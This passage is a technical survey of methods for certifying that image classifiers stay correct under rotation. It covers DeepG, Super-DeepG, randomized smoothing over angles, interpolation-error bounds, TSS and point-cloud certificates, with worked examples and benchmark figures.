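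The third step uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the pixel value minus the line can change per radian. If this difference is r at the middle of an interval of width w, it is at least r − Lw/2 throughout the interval. If this bound is too loose, DeepG divides the interval and repeats the calculation on each part, starting with the least favourable.

The classifier must pass verification on every piece of the angle range. If it fails on one, the image may still be safe, because the enclosing set also contains arrays that no rotation produces, and the verifier's bounds are loose.

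DeepG produces a much tighter enclosure by treating the whole operation as one function of the angle. An earlier method computed a range of possible values for every intermediate result, so its errors accumulated. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, the earlier method certified 7.1 percent of the correctly classified images, and DeepG certified 87.8 percent. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, the figures were 28.4 and 87.8 percent. A random search found rotations that the CIFAR-10 classifier got wrong for another 10.8 percent of the images. DeepG's result and the search result correspond to 65 and 8 images out of 74, which leaves one undecided.

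### Super-DeepG

DeepG is slow because it solves a separate optimization problem for every pixel and refines its intervals one after another. In April 2026 Cohen and colleagues published Super-DeepG, which replaces both procedures with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

Super-DeepG's first change is to try each sample as a point of contact for the lower line, because the best line must touch at least one sample. If it touched none, the program could raise it and reduce the average gap. The other samples limit the slope of a line through the chosen point, and the best slope is always at one end of the permitted range. The program computes one candidate line per sample and keeps the best. In the digit example, the chosen line touches the first and last samples.

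The second change divides each piece into equal intervals from the start, using enough of them to match DeepG's precision, and corrects the line in one pass. For MNIST, 250 intervals per degree were enough. Sampling ten angles per piece worked about as well as sampling a thousand.

In the following comparison, both systems certified the same percentage of the first 100 test images:

| Images and range | Piece size | Correct unrotated | Certified | DeepG, per image | Super-DeepG, per image | Speed-up |
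|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s | 526 times |
| MNIST, ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48.38 s | 1.14 s | 42 times |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s | 315 times |

DeepG ran on an ordinary 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor, so the speed-up comes partly from the hardware. In the first two rows, shrinking the pieces from 6 degrees to 1 raises the certified share from 86 percent to every image that the network classifies correctly, because a straight line follows a pixel's value more closely over a smaller angle.

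*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) also tightens the enclosure, but by using several line segments per pixel. With pieces of 6 degrees, its method certified 91 percent of the MNIST images in 28.3 seconds each, compared with 86 percent for Super-DeepG. Super-DeepG surpasses this result when it uses smaller pieces.

FGV, a faster verifier, gives each pixel only a fixed range of values on each piece. FGV and Super-DeepG both certified about 63 percent of images, in about one second each, on CIFAR-10 networks trained to suit FGV. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, FGV certified at most 23 percent of images, however small the pieces.

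Larger images remain difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18 percent of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.73 seconds per image. The network classified 59 percent of images correctly without rotation, so 41 percent were classified correctly but not certified. For these images, the result does not show whether some rotation causes a mistake or the bounds were too loose.

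### One rotation at a time

Neither DeepG nor Super-DeepG needs rotations to compose, because every array in the set comes from rotating the reference image once. The lines bound the actual output of that rotation, including its blur and black corners. Splitting the range of angles does not require composition either. The intervals from 0 to 1 degree and from 1 to 2 degrees together cover all angles from 0 to 2, and the program computes a 2-degree rotation directly from the original image.

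For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover an image that a program has rotated twice. A double rotation has two angles, so covering it in pieces of 1 degree, with each angle between −30 and 30 degrees, would take 3,600 pairs of pieces instead of the 60 pieces needed for a single rotation. The lines would also have to bound pixel values that the program has interpolated twice. Balunović and colleagues certify combinations such as rotation with scaling, but their formula combines the movements first and interpolates once. A program that rotates an image, stores it and then scales it produces different arrays.

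Some omissions are easy to repair. Cohen and colleagues define the rotated image without rounding to 8 bits. Rounding changes a value on the scale from 0 to 1 by at most 1/510, or about 0.002, so lowering every lower line and raising every upper line by that amount would account for the rounding. A different fill or centre requires new lines, which the same method can compute. Cohen and colleagues' formula has a half-pixel offset, so a certificate based on that formula would not cover software that rotates images about their true centre.

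The proof starts from the unrotated image, and this is the hardest limitation to remove. A classifier in use may receive only the rotated copy, without the angle or the original image from which the lines must start.

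## Certificates that smooth over rotation angles

Randomized smoothing works for large networks because it uses only a classifier's answers and requires no calculation through the network's layers. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which runs f on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The original method alters the copies by adding random noise to every pixel. Fischer and colleagues instead rotate them by random angles, to get a guarantee in degrees. Their proof uses the composition law, which says that rotating by one angle and then another is the same as rotating once by their sum. Rotating a digital image doesn't satisfy this law exactly, so the proof has to be modified for pixel-level rotation.

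### The radius formula and the step that fails

The version for pixel noise is a theorem that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019. Suppose that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that f gives the noisy copies the label A with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the label A to every image closer to the original than

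r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences.

To certify angles, let T_θ(x) be the pixel-level rotation of image x by θ, and let g run f on T_β(x) for random angles β with standard deviation σ. If rotations composed, the same formula would give a radius in degrees. With σ = 30 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it gives 38.4 degrees. The proof goes as follows for an image that an attacker has turned by a positive angle γ:

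1. To label T_γ(x), g runs f on T_β(T_γ(x)), with β random.
2. **Replace T_β(T_γ(x)) with T_(β+γ)(x).**
3. The total angle β + γ follows the same bell curve as β, but centred on γ instead of 0. The attack has therefore only moved the curve from which g draws its angles.
4. In the worst case, f answers A only at angles on the side away from γ. The probability of A then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − γ/σ), and the probability of any other label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + γ/σ).
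5. A stays ahead as long as γ is less than r.

Step 2 uses the composition law, and the other steps are ordinary probability. Li and colleagues illustrate how the law fails with a photograph turned twice by 15 degrees, which looks very similar to the same photograph turned once by 30 degrees but has different pixel values. If the attacker supplies the 15-degree image, g averages f's outputs over rotations of that image, while p_A and p_B describe rotations of the original.

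Suppose the three-by-three image with the value 200 at (1, 0) is rotated using bilinear interpolation and black fill. Two counterclockwise turns of 15 degrees leave 102.5 at (1, 0) and 57.4 at (1, 1), while one turn of 30 degrees leaves 86.6 and 80.4. The distance between the two results across all nine pixels is 28.0.

### Why a certificate for the received image can miss the original

With pixel noise, the certificate can start from either the original image x or the received image x′ = x + δ. If the certified radius around x′ exceeds the size of δ, the certified set contains x, so both images get the same label, and the user doesn't need to see x.

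With rotation, a certificate around x′ = T_γ(x) covers the images T_β(x′) for a range of angles β. Turning x′ by β = −γ should give x, but interpolation has changed the pixels. In the three-by-three example, the image turned by 15 degrees has no value above 143.2. Bilinear interpolation only averages, so no further rotation can produce the original's value of 200, and the original is outside the certified set however large the certified angle.

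The certificate therefore has to start from x and reach x′, even when the classifier receives only x′.

### Tolerating the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues repair step 2 by making f insensitive to the difference between the two images. They define the interpolation error as

ε(β, γ, x) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_(β+γ)(x)

and look for a number E that its size does not exceed. If the inner classifier f gives the same label to all images within distance E of T_(β+γ)(x), it gives T_β(T_γ(x)) that label too. The images still differ, but the answers agree, which is all the proof needs.

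They build this inner classifier by ordinary smoothing with pixel noise. The full classifier therefore rotates the image by many random angles and runs a neural network on many noisy versions of each rotated copy. For one MNIST image, they used 200 angles with 10,000 noisy versions each, or two million runs of the network.

The pixel noise has to account for only the interpolation error, not the whole effect of the rotation. In the three-by-three example, rotating the original by 30 degrees changes it by a distance of about 140, five times the interpolation error of 28.0.

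A bound that holds for every β would be hard to compute and probably too large to use. Fischer and colleagues instead require that, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the random choice of β, the error stays within E for every attack angle γ in the permitted range. They then replace p_A with p_A − ρ and p_B with p_B + ρ in the radius formula. In their main experiments ρ is 0.001, so this reduces the radius only slightly.

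The certification method uses interval arithmetic to bound the largest error over a range of attack angles, computing a lower and an upper limit for each quantity instead of a single value. The bound may be higher than the true maximum but never lower, and splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens it.

### Heuristic, distributional and individual guarantees

There are several ways to obtain E, and they support different claims:

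| Method | Treatment of the interpolation error | What the result promises |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Ignored | Nothing certain |
| Distributional, shared E | One bound, estimated from training images | The received image and its original get the same label, for a stated share of images |
| Distributional, separate E | A bound for each test image, computed from the known original | An expected rate of robustness on new images of the same kind |
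| Individual | A bound that covers every possible original of the received image | This image and its original get the same label |

The last three also depend on random sampling, so each certificate holds with 99 percent confidence.

The heuristic method is fast, taking about one second per image, and works well in practice. Fischer and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, using the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees for each image. An ordinary network classified 26 percent of the rotated images correctly, and smoothing over angles raised this to 85 percent. They tested both classifiers on the same rotated images, so a search aimed at the smoothed one might find more failures.

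Its radius is not a certificate, however. When Fischer and colleagues computed the radius for 30 CIFAR-10 images and tried random rotations within it, the label changed for 14 of them. With a circular mask and a network retrained to use it, the label changed for 10. When they replaced each double rotation with a single rotation of the original image by the summed angle, none of the labels changed. This is direct evidence that the failure of the composition law caused the changes.

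A distributional guarantee with a separate E supports statements such as "this classifier is provably robust on 90 percent of test images". The DeepG results are of this kind, and they are useful for comparing classifiers before deployment. But such a guarantee does not establish whether a particular rotated photograph has the same label as its unseen original. A guarantee with a shared E can establish this, with a small probability that E does not cover the photograph. Fischer and colleagues used a shared E on 100 MNIST images that an attack had rotated by up to 30 degrees. For 91 of them, the label was correct and they certified that it matched the original's.

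### Working back to the original pixels

For an individual guarantee, the program has to bound the error without knowing x or γ. Because T_γ(x) is the received image x′, the error equals T_β(x′) − T_(β+γ)(x). The program can compute the first term directly. For the second, it calculates a range for each pixel of x that includes that pixel's value in every possible original.

Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with a digit that an attacker has rotated by between 23 and 26 degrees. They give pixel centres odd whole-number coordinates, so neighbouring pixels are two units apart. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The task is to find p, the original value at (3, 3), from a value of about 0.9 at (5, 1) in the rotated image.

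1. **Find the donor region.** Turning (5, 1) back by every angle from 23 to 26 degrees traces a short arc. A box around it runs from 4.06 to 4.21 horizontally and from 2.85 to 3.11 vertically.
2. **Find the smallest weight.** The donor position that tells us least about p is the one farthest from (3, 3). In the part of the box above 3, this is the corner (4.21, 3.11). Bilinear interpolation there gives p a weight of (1 − 1.21/2)(1 − 0.11/2) = 0.373. The other three pixels share the remaining 0.627.
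3. **Assume the worst about the other pixels.** Their values are between 0 and 1. If all three are 1, then 0.9 = 0.373p + 0.627, so p is 0.73. If all three are 0, p would have to be about 2.4, which is impossible, so the upper limit stays at 1.
4. **Combine the constraints.** The part of the box below 3 gives a slightly lower limit of 0.72, and the program must allow for both parts. Other pixels of the rotated image also depend on p, and their constraints raise the limit again.

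So p lies between 0.73 and 1. The program does the same for every pixel, then repeats the calculation with the new ranges instead of 0 to 1, which narrows them further. It also divides the possible attack angles into small intervals. Often no original could have produced the received image at any angle in an interval, so the program discards that interval, which speeds up the calculation.

The smoothed classifier was correct for 82 percent of MNIST images that an attack had rotated by up to 10 degrees. For 81 percent, Fischer and colleagues could certify that the rotated image got the same label as the original. Bounding the error took 0.26 seconds per image, and the smoothing took 25 seconds.

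The method fails on large photographs. On ImageNet, the ranges for some pixels stay so wide that the estimate of E is around 40, but it would have to be at most 2 to be usable. A person can still easily recognise the reconstructed images, which suggests that a better calculation might succeed.

### How much accuracy the certificates keep

Fischer and colleagues found a programming error after publishing their paper in 2020, and credit two TSS researchers with pointing out a bug. The figures below come from the corrected version. They use a shared E and show the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the given angle. Restricted ImageNet is a 10-class subset of ImageNet.

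| Images | E | Images covered by E | Network alone | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 98% | 89% | 88% | 87% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 99% | 56% | 32% | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet, sampled attacks only | 1.20 | 97% | 78% | 74% | 72% | 68% | 61% |
| ImageNet, sampled attacks only | 1.20 | 97% | 38% | 23% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

An error of 0.45 is small. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it would change each by about 4 of 255 brightness levels. But a network must meet a strict requirement before it can be proven to tolerate this error. With the pixel noise used for MNIST, which has a standard deviation of 0.25, the network must give the same label to at least 96.4 percent of the noisy versions of each rotated copy.

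Most of the drop in accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is already present at 0 degrees, and certified accuracy then falls slowly as the angle grows. The main difficulty is therefore tolerating pixel noise, which Fischer and colleagues also name as the chief limit of their method. On MNIST, the number of samples also limits the certified radius. The median radius was 57.2 degrees, about the largest the method can certify with 200 random angles, even if f gives the same answer at all of them.

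The two ImageNet rows have a weaker guarantee. Finding the worst attack angle for many large images took too much computation, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among ten random angles. Formally, these certificates hold only against an attacker who also picks angles at random. An attacker who searches for the worst angle might cause a larger error than E.

Raising E covers more images but certifies fewer. On ImageNet, an E of 0.95 covers 75 percent of the images and certifies 12 percent at 30 degrees. Raising it to 1.35 covers 99 percent but certifies only 6 percent.

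### What the mask and the blur contribute

All of these results require two steps that Fischer and colleagues apply before classification. A circular mask first removes the filled corners. A Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours using bell-curve weights, then removes fine detail, where most of the remaining error lies. The table shows the largest error they observed with each combination.

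| Images | Neither | Mask only | Blur only | Mask and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.51 | 2.47 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.17 | 2.66 | 6.08 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 75.69 | 9.25 | 70.66 | 0.91 |

The mask makes no difference on MNIST if the program also blurs the image, because the corners of MNIST images are already black. On ImageNet, removing the mask increases the error almost eightyfold. The mask is essential for individual guarantees even on MNIST, because the lost corners could have held any value.

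The certified classifier masks and blurs every image it receives, including unrotated ones, and the guarantee applies to the classifier with both steps included. The steps therefore do not weaken the proof, but they discard information that the network could have used.

A mask does not help every kind of certificate. When Fischer and colleagues added a mask to DeepG, the number of certified CIFAR-10 images fell from 65 to 32 out of 100. DeepG bounds single rotations of a known original, so making rotations compose more accurately does not help it.

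The bound also depends on the interpolation method. E is 0.55 for bilinear interpolation. With bicubic interpolation, E has to be 1.10 to cover 99 percent of CIFAR-10 images, and a value of 0.55 would cover only 27 percent.

### TSS: noise around sampled rotations

Li and colleagues' TSS, published in 2021, removed the restriction to random attacks on ImageNet. It sorts alterations by whether two applications in a row, each with its own parameter, equal one application with a single parameter. Rotation failed this requirement in the three-by-three example. An alteration is resolvable if it meets the requirement and the single parameter does not depend on the image and varies smoothly and one-to-one with the second of the two original parameters. If the single parameter is the sum of the two, the alteration is additive.

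Gaussian blur is additive if its parameter is the squared width of the blur. Brightness and contrast together are resolvable but not additive. Suppose an alteration adds b to every pixel and multiplies the result by eᵏ. Applying it with (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) is the same as applying it once with k₁ + k₂ and b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂.

Gaussian blur also shows that smoothing does not need all the group laws. No Gaussian blur undoes another, so blurs do not form a group action. But they satisfy the composition law, which is all that step 2 requires, so a certificate that starts from the original image is valid.

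Li and colleagues also count whole-pixel shifts with reflected borders as additive. Taken literally, this is incorrect. Moving the row 1, 2, 3, 4 one place to the right pushes the 4 out of the frame, and reflecting what is left cannot recover it when the row is moved back. Wrap-around borders would make whole-pixel shifts additive.

Li and colleagues call rotation with bilinear interpolation differentially resolvable, which means that a resolvable alteration can turn one rotated version of an image into another. The alteration they choose is adding an array of numbers to the pixels:

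T_α(x) = T_β(x) + (T_α(x) − T_β(x)).

This is true of any two images, so it does not require rotations to compose. It is useful because the difference in brackets is small when α is close to β. TSS therefore does not smooth over angles for rotation. It smooths with pixel noise around many single rotations of the original:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles α₁, …, α_N that cover the range.
2. Run the classifier on noisy versions of each image T_(α_i)(x), and compute the radius within which its label is safe. Let R be the smallest of these radii.
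3. Compute an upper bound M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of the N sampled images.
4. If the label is the same at every sampled angle and M is less than R, the classifier gives that label at every angle in the range.

Li and colleagues also call the distance in step 3 an interpolation error, but it compares two images that were each rotated once, rather than an image rotated twice with one rotated once.

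The bound M comes from a second, finer set of angles. Between each pair of neighbouring sampled angles, the program computes the rotated image at n angles, including the two ends, and measures its squared distance from the images at the ends. If the squared distance changes by at most L per unit of angle, then between two neighbouring fine angles that are w apart, it can exceed the average of its two measured values by at most Lw/2. TSS uses the larger, safe allowance Lw.

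L is a Lipschitz constant that Li and colleagues compute from the image. A pixel's donor position moves faster the farther the pixel is from the centre, and its value changes faster where neighbouring pixels differ more. For each pixel, they therefore multiply its distance from the centre by the largest contrast and the largest brightness along the donor's path. They double each product and add up the results over all pixels. A circular mask keeps this bound valid, because without one a pixel's value could jump when its donor position crosses the edge of the frame.

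This two-level approach, called stratified sampling, greatly reduces computation because the classifier runs only at the N coarse angles, with up to 10,000 noisy versions at each. At the fine angles, the program only rotates the image. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 coarse angles and 200 fine ones in each interval, and computing the bound took less than two seconds per image.

The table covers 500 test images from each collection, and the certificates hold with 99.9 percent confidence. The attacks include searches that adapt to the classifier.

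| Images and range | Certified | TSS under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 97.4% | 98.2% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |

The 30.4 percent on ImageNet covers every angle in the range, including the worst one. Fischer and colleagues' best figure for the same range was 16 percent, and that holds only against random attacks. But on ImageNet, the TSS classifier withstood the attacks hardly better than an ordinary network did, so its advantage there is that its robustness is proven.

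TSS starts from the unrotated test image, so its guarantee is distributional. It does not show that a rotated photograph has the same label as its original when the original is unknown.

### Smoothing and rotation since 2021

*GSmooth* (2022) extended smoothing to alterations that earlier methods could not certify, such as zoom blur and pixelation. For rotations within 10 degrees, it certified 65.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 70.6 percent for TSS. *General Lipschitz* (2023) improved the certificates for many alterations, such as combined changes of contrast and position, but it covers only resolvable ones. *COMMIT* (2024) adapted the approach of TSS to vehicle-detection systems that combine several sensors. It samples angles of a vehicle's rotation about its vertical axis and bounds the changes between them.

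Recent papers still treat smoothing as a leading method for large networks. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the state of the art in certification because it scales well and works with any architecture, and cites Fischer and colleagues' work as its extension to geometric changes. According to the paper, smoothing typically requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples for each input.

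Other work certifies robustness to changes other than rotation angle. Yang, Montague and Liu (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify robustness to semantic changes, such as shape or style, described with text prompts. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) applies smoothing to a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. Its average certified radius is 1.76 times that of an earlier method, but the radius measures changes to pixel values, not to the angle.

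The newest results for rotation come from Super-DeepG, which does not use smoothing. Cohen and colleagues reject smoothing for aircraft systems because they need guarantees that do not depend on random sampling. Super-DeepG certifies 65 percent of CIFAR-10 images within 10 degrees with no chance of sampling error, close to the 70.6 percent that TSS certifies with 99.9 percent confidence. The networks and test images differ, so the comparison is rough. Smoothing has covered rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, compared with 5 degrees for Super-DeepG on the smaller TinyImageNet images.

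A certificate also provides little assurance against other attacks. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and describes the usual smoothing guarantee as one against additive changes, meaning numbers added to the input.

### Point clouds, where rotation is exact

Rotation of a point cloud obeys the group laws, so smoothing over angles about a fixed axis doesn't have to account for interpolation. *TPC* (2022) provides smoothing certificates for point clouds under rotation and other alterations. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, use the group laws differently. They start with a classifier that is exactly invariant under rotation and ask how much this invariance helps to certify it against arbitrary small movements of the points.

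Their smoothing adds independent random noise to every coordinate. This noise has the same distribution in every direction, so rotating it doesn't change its distribution, and the smoothed classifier is as invariant to rotation as the original. If it gives the same label to every cloud within distance r of a cloud X, it must also give that label to every rotation of those clouds. A changed cloud X′ therefore gets the same label as X if some rotation brings it within distance r of X. A standard matrix calculation finds the rotation that brings X′ closest to X.

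They tested this on MNIST digits converted to point clouds. They moved the points by a total distance of 0.1, equal to the standard deviation of the noise, and then rotated the cloud. The ordinary certificate covered almost no clouds once the rotation reached 2 degrees. The average digit has a size of 10.67 (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates), so a 2-degree rotation alone moves it by about 0.37, more than the radius of about 0.32 that they could certify with 10,000 samples. With the invariance-aware certificate, the share of certified clouds stayed almost constant up to 10 degrees, the largest angle they tried.

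Schuchardt and Günnemann also derived the best certificate that the invariance allows. For rotation, it is strictly stronger in theory than the simpler method, but in the test with rotated clouds it certified no clouds that the simpler method had missed.

Neither part of the simpler argument works for interpolated images. Rotating a received photograph back does not bring it close enough to the original, because the image is blurred and its corners are lost. Interpolation also averages the noise of neighbouring pixels, so the noise is weaker and no longer independent between pixels. Smoothing with pixel noise therefore need not preserve a network's invariance to these rotations.

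Schuchardt and Günnemann leave invariances of flat images to future work, but they prove that smoothing preserves invariance when the group only rearranges the points. The same proof applies to pixels, and a quarter turn of a square image only rearranges them. If a network is exactly invariant to quarter turns, a pixel-noise certificate for one photograph therefore also covers its other three quarter-turn orientations, with the same radius.
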